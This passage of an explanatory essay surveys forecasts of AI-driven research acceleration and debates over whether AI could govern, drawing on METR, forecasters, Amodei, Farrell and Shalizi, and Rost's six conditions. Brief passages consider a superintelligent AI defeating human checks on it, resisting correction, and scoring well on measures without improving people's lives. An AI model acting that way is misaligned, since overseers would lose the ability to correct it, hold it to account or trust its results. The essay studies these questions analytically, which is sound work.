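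METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question METR's independence because it relies on the company's cooperation for access. However, METR's conclusion is less convenient for Anthropic than the company's own "not yet by a factor of 2". In a separate review, METR (2026) judged it plausible that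 Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

This does not necessarily contradict Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the loop is too weak. AI tools could double the pace of research once and leave it there, much as a better microscope would. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if the resulting improvements keep raising the pace. METR would need several measurements over time to detect that, and it has published one.

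### Two readings of the same year

In September, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warned of an "intelligence explosion" in a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reports their view that society is not ready for it. Some tentative extrapolations in the paper suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Senior people at both companies can see data that outsiders can't, which makes their warning more credible, but they also have a commercial interest in people believing their products are powerful.

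Naam (2026) took the opposite view the same month in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. As Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises it, Naam argued that OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short pieces of research, that diminishing returns would make each gain in capability add less speed, that progress would need exponentially more chips and money, and that there was no sign yet of faster progress. METR's November report weakens the last point but not the others. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas similarly found that each unit of AI progress had cost more than the one before.

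The writer Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where persistence and a wide search can turn up many overlooked improvements. AI went from adding numbers unreliably in 2023 to producing advanced proofs in 2026. The comparison works well for research problems where ideas can be tested quickly, such as making a program run faster. It works less well for deciding which expensive experiment to run, because a researcher gets few chances to learn from the results.

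### When forecasters expect what

Forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades, partly because the forecasters are predicting different things.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | an AI passes a set of tests, including a long conversation with expert judges and assembling a model car | October 2032 |
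| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, spring 2026 | AI is better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| The same 2023 survey | machines can do every job fully, and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

Answers to the 2023 survey depended heavily on wording. According to Sarma and colleagues, its questions about when machines will outperform people at every task and when they will be able to do every job gave medians 69 years apart, although a machine that can do the first should be able to do the second. Even rewording the same question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

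The AI Futures Project is a small research group whose scenario *AI 2027* described AI automating its own development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues cite METR's report as the biggest reason for their latest forecast. They take METR's figure of about twofold progress, attribute most of the increase to AI, and estimate an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. Simple extrapolations from there put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to cases that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027.

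If they had started from 1.4, the figure that includes other companies' models, and attributed the same 80 percent to AI, the speed-up would have been only about 1.3 times. Their forecast therefore depends a lot on data that Anthropic has not published, and it assumes that the acceleration continues. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is worried about AI, still puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 below 50 percent.

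The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80 percent median chance that most of its members will agree before 2100 that AI of this kind exists. Its date of 2050 assumes that they will, so the panel's answers imply a chance of roughly 40 percent by 2050. Superforecasters who answered the same question gave 2047. The definition is strict, because a single office occupation in which good professionals still beat AI would delay the date. The panel answered in April and May, before the strongest current models and METR's report appeared.

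The Metaculus date combines estimates from about 1,900 people who may have different reasons for them, so it can't be traced to one assumption. It also depends partly on progress in robotics, which governing may not require, because the AI must be able to assemble a model car. The Metaculus date for a weaker set of tests without robotics is August 2028.

Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+" because further gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are expensive. His forecast would fail if AI researchers found much cheaper methods. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks they lack the understanding of the physical world that people and animals get from experience. If he is right, AI that speeds up research on language models would improve them but would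 not lead to human-level intelligence until researchers adopted a different design.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, treats three courses as plausible up to 2030. AI progress could slow or plateau if data or energy runs short, continue steadily, or accelerate sharply if AI speeds up AI research.

### How earlier forecasts did

Forecasters have erred in both directions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to about 75 percent. The scenario placed the jump from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, that jump would come between late 2027 and mid-2029.

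Then the same group underestimated the effect of AI on research. Three months before METR's report, even the group's most aggressive forecaster had modelled the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November 2026 at less than 4 percent. The group has moved its dates accordingly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new time-horizon measurements and a lower estimate of the horizon the job requires. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers, partly because it was unclear whether any finite time horizon would be enough to replace them.

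Larger groups of forecasters have mostly underestimated the pace of progress. Their median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But benchmarks are the easiest part of these forecasts to check, and a panel that underestimates test scores could still be right about whole occupations.

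### Better at research, or better at everything?

An AI could be superhuman at AI research and still be unable to do all office work. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. That would require skill at AI research to spread quickly to other fields.

Cunningham and colleagues show how AI could speed up its own research without improving as quickly at other work. In one version of their model, AI has a narrow capability, which improves algorithms, and a broad one, which does other valuable work. Only the narrow capability feeds back into research, so this loop can accelerate while broad capability improves slowly for lack of data. Some of the narrow gains would probably spill over, since the same skills help with coding and mathematics. An AI that improves itself every week might soon write much better traffic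 models for a city's congestion toll, but it would still have to wait months to learn whether drivers had changed their habits.

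## How do beliefs about AI growth shape views on whether AI could govern?

Whether people think AI could run a society depends partly on whether they expect its capability to keep rising or level off. It also depends on whether they think a good enough reasoner, working from data that someone can collect, would predict and steer societies better than humans do. People who agree that AI will become very capable can therefore still disagree about whether it could govern.

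### Returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects very capable AI but doubts that it could plan an economy. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. To work out what it could achieve, he borrows the economists' idea of marginal return, the extra output from one more unit of an input. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring another pilot, and more intelligence is similarly useless when something else is in short supply. Amodei lists five possible limits: the speed of the outside world, data, the predictability of complex systems, what people and their laws will allow, and what physics permits.

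Suppose a city needs one month to design each change to its toll and six months to see the effect. It can make about 17 changes in ten years. An AI that designs each change in a day raises that to nearly 20, but more intelligence can't push it past 20. A clever adviser could still learn more from each change, or suggest trying different tolls on different roads at once. Amodei likewise expects AI to find ways around most of the other limits over time.

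He thinks the returns to intelligence are high in biology and less certain in economics. He suspects that an economy resembles a chaotic system and that people have to manage it in a mostly decentralised way. He also thinks governments neither will nor should hand economic policy to an AI. In a footnote he acknowledges Brynjolfsson's counterargument that large companies are starting to centralise much of the knowledge needed to run an economy centrally.

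Yet Amodei also thinks that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" might match or beat the growth of about 10 percent a year that several East Asian economies sustained in the late twentieth century. These views are compatible because the East Asian planners promoted exports and used a few other policy tools, which takes much less knowledge than setting the output of every factory. But other governments that tried to promote industry did much worse, so these East Asian successes don't show how much a smarter finance minister would add.

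### Has government outgrown the human mind?

Atreides (2023), in *The Human Governance Problem*, argues that even a moderately sized city is already too complex for people to manage well. The examples include the American tariff schedule, which runs to 4,334 pages, and the Colorado River, from which southwestern states have allotted themselves more water than it usually carries. Atreides proposes that artificial general intelligence that can expand its own mind to fit the problem should advise governments but not make the decisions. Atreides is chief operating officer of the company AGI Laboratory, and the paper mentions such systems "being prepared at our own lab", so the author has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

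The examples show that governments perform badly, but not that greater intelligence would help. People can already see that a river cannot supply more water than it carries. Getting some states to accept less is harder, and an adviser cannot force them to. The tariff schedule is a better example, because an AI could read all of it and find the contradictions. Removing them would still require confronting the industries that benefit.

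Others expect AI to do more than advise. In a 2025 paper, Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier argued that AI would soon match or exceed human decision-making in every field, and described a single system that could perform all of a bureaucracy's tasks. They accepted that this might make government harder to understand and citizens less free. *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 essay by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi for the Knight First Amendment Institute, discusses that paper. It also quotes Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, who reportedly predicts "AI as governments". Ball has written that a leader's orders become less accurate as they pass down a chain of command, whereas AI agents could all carry them out at once.

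### Doubts that do not depend on a plateau

Farrell and Shalizi reply that officials do much more than carry out orders. Many of their decisions involve aims that have no common measure. In the 1930s the Work Projects Administration, an American job-creation agency, had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping the unemployed immediately. An AI can find the best mix only after someone has decided how much of one aim to give up for the other. Such choices come up at every level of an organisation, so a leader cannot settle them all in advance.

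They also argue that any system for managing millions of people has to simplify them, and that simplification benefits some people and harms others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers would not have to inspect every load. The owners of grain elevators then mixed good grain with poorer grain until the blend barely qualified for the higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how. AI models also simplify, and because developers train them to do well on average, they tend to do worst on rare or new cases. A clerk who meets an unusual benefits claim may reconsider what the rule is for, while a program may apply the rule with unjustified confidence.

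The argument about rare cases is weaker than the one about conflicting aims. Officials also mishandle unusual claims, and a stronger model might recognise more of them. Farrell and Shalizi expect any AI descended from current technology to struggle with rare cases, but it could still handle them better than officials do. They decline to forecast AI's capability, and their case against an AI bureaucracy doesn't depend on AI progress levelling off.

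In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a separate species. Much of their argument concerns how quickly people put inventions to use. In slides of the same name, based on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method, such as language models, from the products built on it and from people's gradual adaptation to those products. For example, a model might pass every test of tax law years before a tax office reorganises its work to use it.

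This argument is about delay and does not require a ceiling on AI's capability. *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee AI that chief executives could trust with most of the big decisions in running a company. If AI could do that, it would be hard to argue that it was too weak to advise a government.

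Critics dispute the delay as well. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress faces strict speed limits. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is not normal technology*, says that the predictions about forecasting and persuasion in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay are outdated or soon will be. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. AI has since roughly matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a tie that casts doubt on the prediction but does not refute it.

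Yoshua Bengio once suggested a limit on AI capability itself. In *Superintelligence*, a blog post replying to a January 2022 newspaper article, he was confident that people could build AI smarter than themselves, but much less sure that they could build AI "wildly more intelligent", because many computing problems hit an "exponential wall of difficulty". The post did not discuss whether AI could govern, but checking every combination of a city's possible projects is one such problem. Human governments face the same difficulty and use approximate answers, as an AI could. The post is a poor guide to Bengio's present views, since he joined the warning about an intelligence explosion in September 2026.

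### Combining the two beliefs

The table places these writers by what they wrote.

| | Societies yield to better reasoning | Societies mostly do not |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability keeps rising** | Bullock and colleagues; Ball; Atreides, for advice only | Amodei, on planning a whole economy |
| **Capability levels off** | None of these writers | Narayanan and Kapoor come closest |

Some of the placements need qualifying. Amodei belongs in the left-hand column on the choice of a few economic policies. Atreides expects progress to come from a new kind of AI and thinks poorly of systems that predict the next word. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more for slow effects than for a fixed ceiling on AI. Farrell and Shalizi belong in the right-hand column but take no position on growth. Bengio leans towards the lower row in his 2022 post but takes no position there on whether societies can be understood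 through reasoning. Dettmers also takes no position on this in his argument that hardware will soon stop improving.

None of these writers holds the position in the lower left-hand cell, but it is coherent. Cottrell and Cockshott thought in 1993 that the computers of the time could balance a national plan. Someone who agrees with them could expect AI growth to level off soon and still favour an AI planner.

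The dispute over AI growth matters most to people who think better reasoning could make complex societies governable by AI. In their view, AI could plateau just short of the ability needed to govern, or reach it with a few more years of growth. People who doubt that better reasoning would be enough would give much the same answer whichever growth curve turned out to be correct.

A forecast about AI can also influence what someone believes about societies. A person who expects superintelligence may blame every failed social prediction on today's forecasters. Such blame is reasonable only when the forecaster misread available information.

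### What a steeper curve would answer

Some common objections to rule by AI concern the weaknesses of current systems. Faster AI growth would overcome these objections, but would do much less to address the others.

| Objection | Would much stronger AI answer it? |
|---|---|
| Computing a national plan takes too long | Mostly, though not by finding exact answers to the hardest problems |
| Models forecast badly or fail at long tasks | Yes, as far as the data allow |
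| Nobody has recorded the relevant facts | Partly, by working out what to collect |
| Some knowledge does not exist until firms compete | Only a little, by making better guesses about what to try |
| People react to forecasts and policies | Partly, by anticipating reactions, if any forecast would hold |
| People want different things | No, though it could suggest compromises |

The people an AI governs would have stronger AI too. Atreides warns that if every small business could get tax advice as good as a multinational's, countries that had not closed their loopholes would face an economic crisis. A tax office with a better AI might then do no better than before, because taxpayers would have better AI as well.

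The same contest takes place inside governments. China's leaders have rewarded provincial officials for economic growth, and the officials responded by manipulating the figures. Farrell and Shalizi expect the manipulation to continue if the leaders rely on AI-written assessments, because local officials can direct their staff to write documents that mislead the AI. Whether the central government or the provinces would gain depends on who has the better tools and who controls the records, which a growth curve for AI as a whole does not show.

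### Better than existing governments?

Defenders of rule by AI can reply that an AI need only govern better than existing governments. If so, the growth curve matters less. If AI progress levelled off next year, an AI might still handle procurement better than a corrupt office does, even if it could never run an economy.

For a narrow task with a clear result, comparing the AI's average performance with that of officials is the right test. If officials wrongly reject 8 percent of valid benefits claims and an AI wrongly rejects 3 percent, the AI's mistakes are no reason to leave the decisions to officials, who make more. For wider powers, this comparison leaves out how mistakes combine.

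Suppose 100 cities govern themselves and each has a 10 percent chance of a serious failure in any year. About ten fail in a typical year, and if the failures are independent, the chance of 30 or more failing together is less than one in a million. Then suppose one AI runs them all and cuts each city's yearly chance of a serious failure to 5 percent. The average falls to five cities a year, but if a flaw in the AI affects every city alike, all 100 fail together about once in 20 years. Some cities might still prefer to govern themselves, because a failing city can get help from its neighbours only if they are not failing too. Using different AI systems in different cities would reduce this risk if the systems did not share the same flaw.

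Elected governments can also be removed, so a fair comparison has to include what happens after a failure as well as how often failures occur. History suggests that institutions can get much worse than many voters may think. Farrell and Shalizi recall that in Maoist China, provinces exaggerated their harvests, the central authorities took the crops, and more than 30 million people starved.

The reply also wrongly compares an AI ruler with a government that has no AI advice. Elected politicians could use an AI that was good enough to rule as an adviser instead. Suppose the present government scores 50 on some measure of results, an AI ruler would score 70, and the present government with the AI's advice would score 65. Handing over power would then gain 5 points, not 20. If politicians ignored most of the advice, the gap would be wider and the case for an AI ruler stronger, though voters can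 replace politicians who ignore good advice.

### Being right and being in charge

Even an AI that governed better than any elected government might not be entitled to rule. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the assumption that knowing best gives someone the right to command. His answer to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know that a patient should stop smoking, but this does not entitle the doctor to search the patient's house for cigarettes.

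The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote the best-known modern criticism of guardianship, which is rule by people with superior knowledge. He argued that the knowledge and virtue it requires are practically impossible to find, and that no group has shown that it has them. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that a superintelligent AI might have the required knowledge. AI growth could therefore weaken this part of Dahl's argument, though it would not supply the virtue. No amount of growth would weaken Estlund's argument.

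In 2016, the philosopher John Danaher argued that under what he called algocracy, or rule by algorithm, people might lose the ability to understand and take part in the decisions that govern them, even if the decisions were good. AI growth would make this concern more serious as AI reasoning moved further beyond human reasoning.

A survey about medicine suggests that many people don't think greater accuracy is enough to put AI in charge. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans in March who should read their medical scans if AI were proven more accurate than a person. Only 3 percent wanted to rely on AI alone, while 81 percent wanted AI and a human together. Some of the 81 percent may have thought that the pair would be more accurate still, so the answers are weak evidence about who people think should be in charge.

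### Rost's six conditions

Rost considers a superintelligent AI with a limited job, such as checking that countries keep to a treaty. A constitution sets its powers, people can override it, its mandate must be renewed regularly, and it at least tries to do what it was told. Rost tests this arrangement against six conditions drawn from political theory and AI safety research.

| Condition | What it requires | Rost's finding |
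|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | fails, and needs new theory |
| Non-domination | people can contest and control the authority | fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | power stays at the lowest level able to do the job | fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | the rest of government survives if the AI breaks down | fails, but better design might help |
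| Accountability | someone can demand answers and impose penalties | depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | people can correct the AI or switch it off | depends on technical progress |

The failure on legitimacy depends on the difference between reasoning that people cannot see and reasoning that they could not follow even if they saw it. Researchers may learn to inspect a model's workings, which would let people see its reasoning. But if an AI governs well because it thinks in ways that no human can, people still won't be able to follow that reasoning.

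Non-domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone has unchecked power to interfere in their lives, even if that power is never used. If an AI could triple a city's toll and nobody could effectively stop it, it would dominate drivers even if it always chose a fair price.

The failure on subsidiarity could happen without anyone breaking the rules. A city might put an AI in charge of its congestion toll, see good results, and add parking, buses and then planning permission. Elected councillors could approve every step and end up with little left to decide. A crisis could speed this up, as could the difficulty of separating policy areas.

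Rost's findings depend on a very large gap in ability between the AI and the people overseeing it. Legislators can supervise a central bank because they can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor with help from their own economists, and appoint someone else. If one of these checks is weak, the others still work. A superintelligent AI could defeat all of them at once, because each works only if people can judge the AI's performance.

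If AI levelled off at the standard of a good team of experts, most of these checks would remain in place. The growth that makes AI better at governing could therefore make it harder to hold to account. Using other AI systems to check the governing one might help overseers, but they would then have to decide whether to trust those systems. Rost suggests having several AI systems check one another to improve resilience and perhaps reduce domination.

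Rost heads an organisation that studies how to govern such systems, and declares this as a competing interest. Rost considers the objection that a ruler no human can understand was bound to fail conditions taken from democratic theory. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results under the same framework, so it is not designed to reject everything. That answers only part of the objection, because none of those institutions has an intellect beyond human understanding. Failing any one of the framework's six conditions is also disqualifying, although Rost admits that existing unelected institutions do not fully meet all of them.

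### Judging an AI by its results

Instrumentalists think that political institutions are legitimate to the extent that they produce just outcomes. On this view, governing well can help justify an AI's authority. People do not need to understand how an AI reasons if they can see that fewer children die, court cases end sooner and wages rise.

The philosopher Joseph Raz offers a related defence. He argues that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people do better at what they already have reason to do. For example, drivers have reason to avoid causing traffic jams, and they may be better at avoiding them if they obey traffic signals than if they use their own judgement at every junction. They need only the record of delays and accidents to assess the signals.

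Rost objects that judging results requires good measures, and that a superintelligent AI might be the only one able to tell whether a measure captures what people value. The AI could also learn to score better on the measure without improving people's lives.

The best instrumentalist answer is to limit the AI to tasks whose results people can check without superhuman intelligence, for example by counting deaths or timing buses. An independent statistics office could collect the figures, similar cities could stay under human control for comparison, and the AI's mandate could expire unless voters renewed it. Under those conditions, an AI could earn limited authority much as a central bank does.

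This defence works best for an administrator with delegated powers and badly for a ruler, who also chooses which results matter. If one party wants lower taxes and another wants shorter hospital queues, no record of past performance can show which should prevail. And if an AI ruled the whole world, there would be no country outside its control to compare its results with.

### What the public says

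In November 2025, Rasmussen Reports (2025) asked young American voters whether, "If AI continues to improve", they would back a plan to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and let an advanced AI make most policy decisions. Twenty percent strongly supported the plan and 21 percent somewhat supported it. Forty-nine percent opposed it, including 34 percent strongly, and 10 percent were unsure. The poll covered 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39, with a margin of error of 3 points, according to The Christian Post's *Survey*. Support reached 55 percent among self-described conservatives.

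The poll's wording probably raised support. Before answering, respondents heard that AI had made significant advances and that many Americans were unhappy with how officials and politicians performed, but they heard nothing about errors or loss of control. The Heartland Institute, a free-market group that co-sponsored the poll, considers the result dangerous. In 98.3 FM The Word's *Four in Ten Young Adults Open to AI-Controlled Government, Survey Finds*, its spokesman Donald Kendal suggested that many young people think institutions are already so broken that AI could hardly make things worse. Respondents did not give this reason themselves.

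Americans as a whole seem more sceptical. In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April, 23 percent trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, while 64 percent trusted it not much or not at all. For unbiased decisions, the figures were 32 and 56 percent. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in February and March 2026, reported by The Washington Times (2026), 26 percent viewed AI favourably and 46 percent unfavourably. But the same voters did not trust either party to handle AI well.

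These polls are not directly comparable with Rasmussen's, because they asked different questions of people of all ages. A person can also distrust AI and still prefer it to politicians. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) describes an earlier survey in which a quarter of the Europeans surveyed preferred to have AI, rather than politicians, make policy decisions. AI was far weaker in 2019 than it is today, so their answers probably reflected their opinion of politicians more than any experience of capable AI.

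Rasmussen asked about support for rule by AI on the condition that AI continues to improve, but did not ask whether respondents expected it to. The poll so cannot show whether people who expect rapid growth are more likely to support rule by AI. That link is an inference from the arguments of writers such as Bullock and Amodei. A pollster could test part of it by asking half the sample the same question without the words "If AI continues to improve", and asking everyone how capable they expect AI to be in ten years.

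### Making rules for AI in time

Beliefs about growth also affect people's confidence that governments can regulate AI. If time horizons double every 4 months, a law that takes two years to write will apply to systems with horizons 64 times as long as when the work began. If they double every 15 months, the horizons will be only about three times as long. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects and think existing institutions can keep AI under human control, according to a course page from Aalborg University. They also warn, in a summary by oliviahelens, that drastic measures meant for superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be normal technology. Bengio, by contrast, argued in his 2022 post that governments should start regulating at once because nobody knows how fast AI will advance. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 65 percent of Americans said the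 government had done too little to regulate AI. The share was 83 percent among people with very negative opinions of AI and 43 percent among those with very positive ones, so this view may reflect dislike of the technology more than any forecast of its growth.
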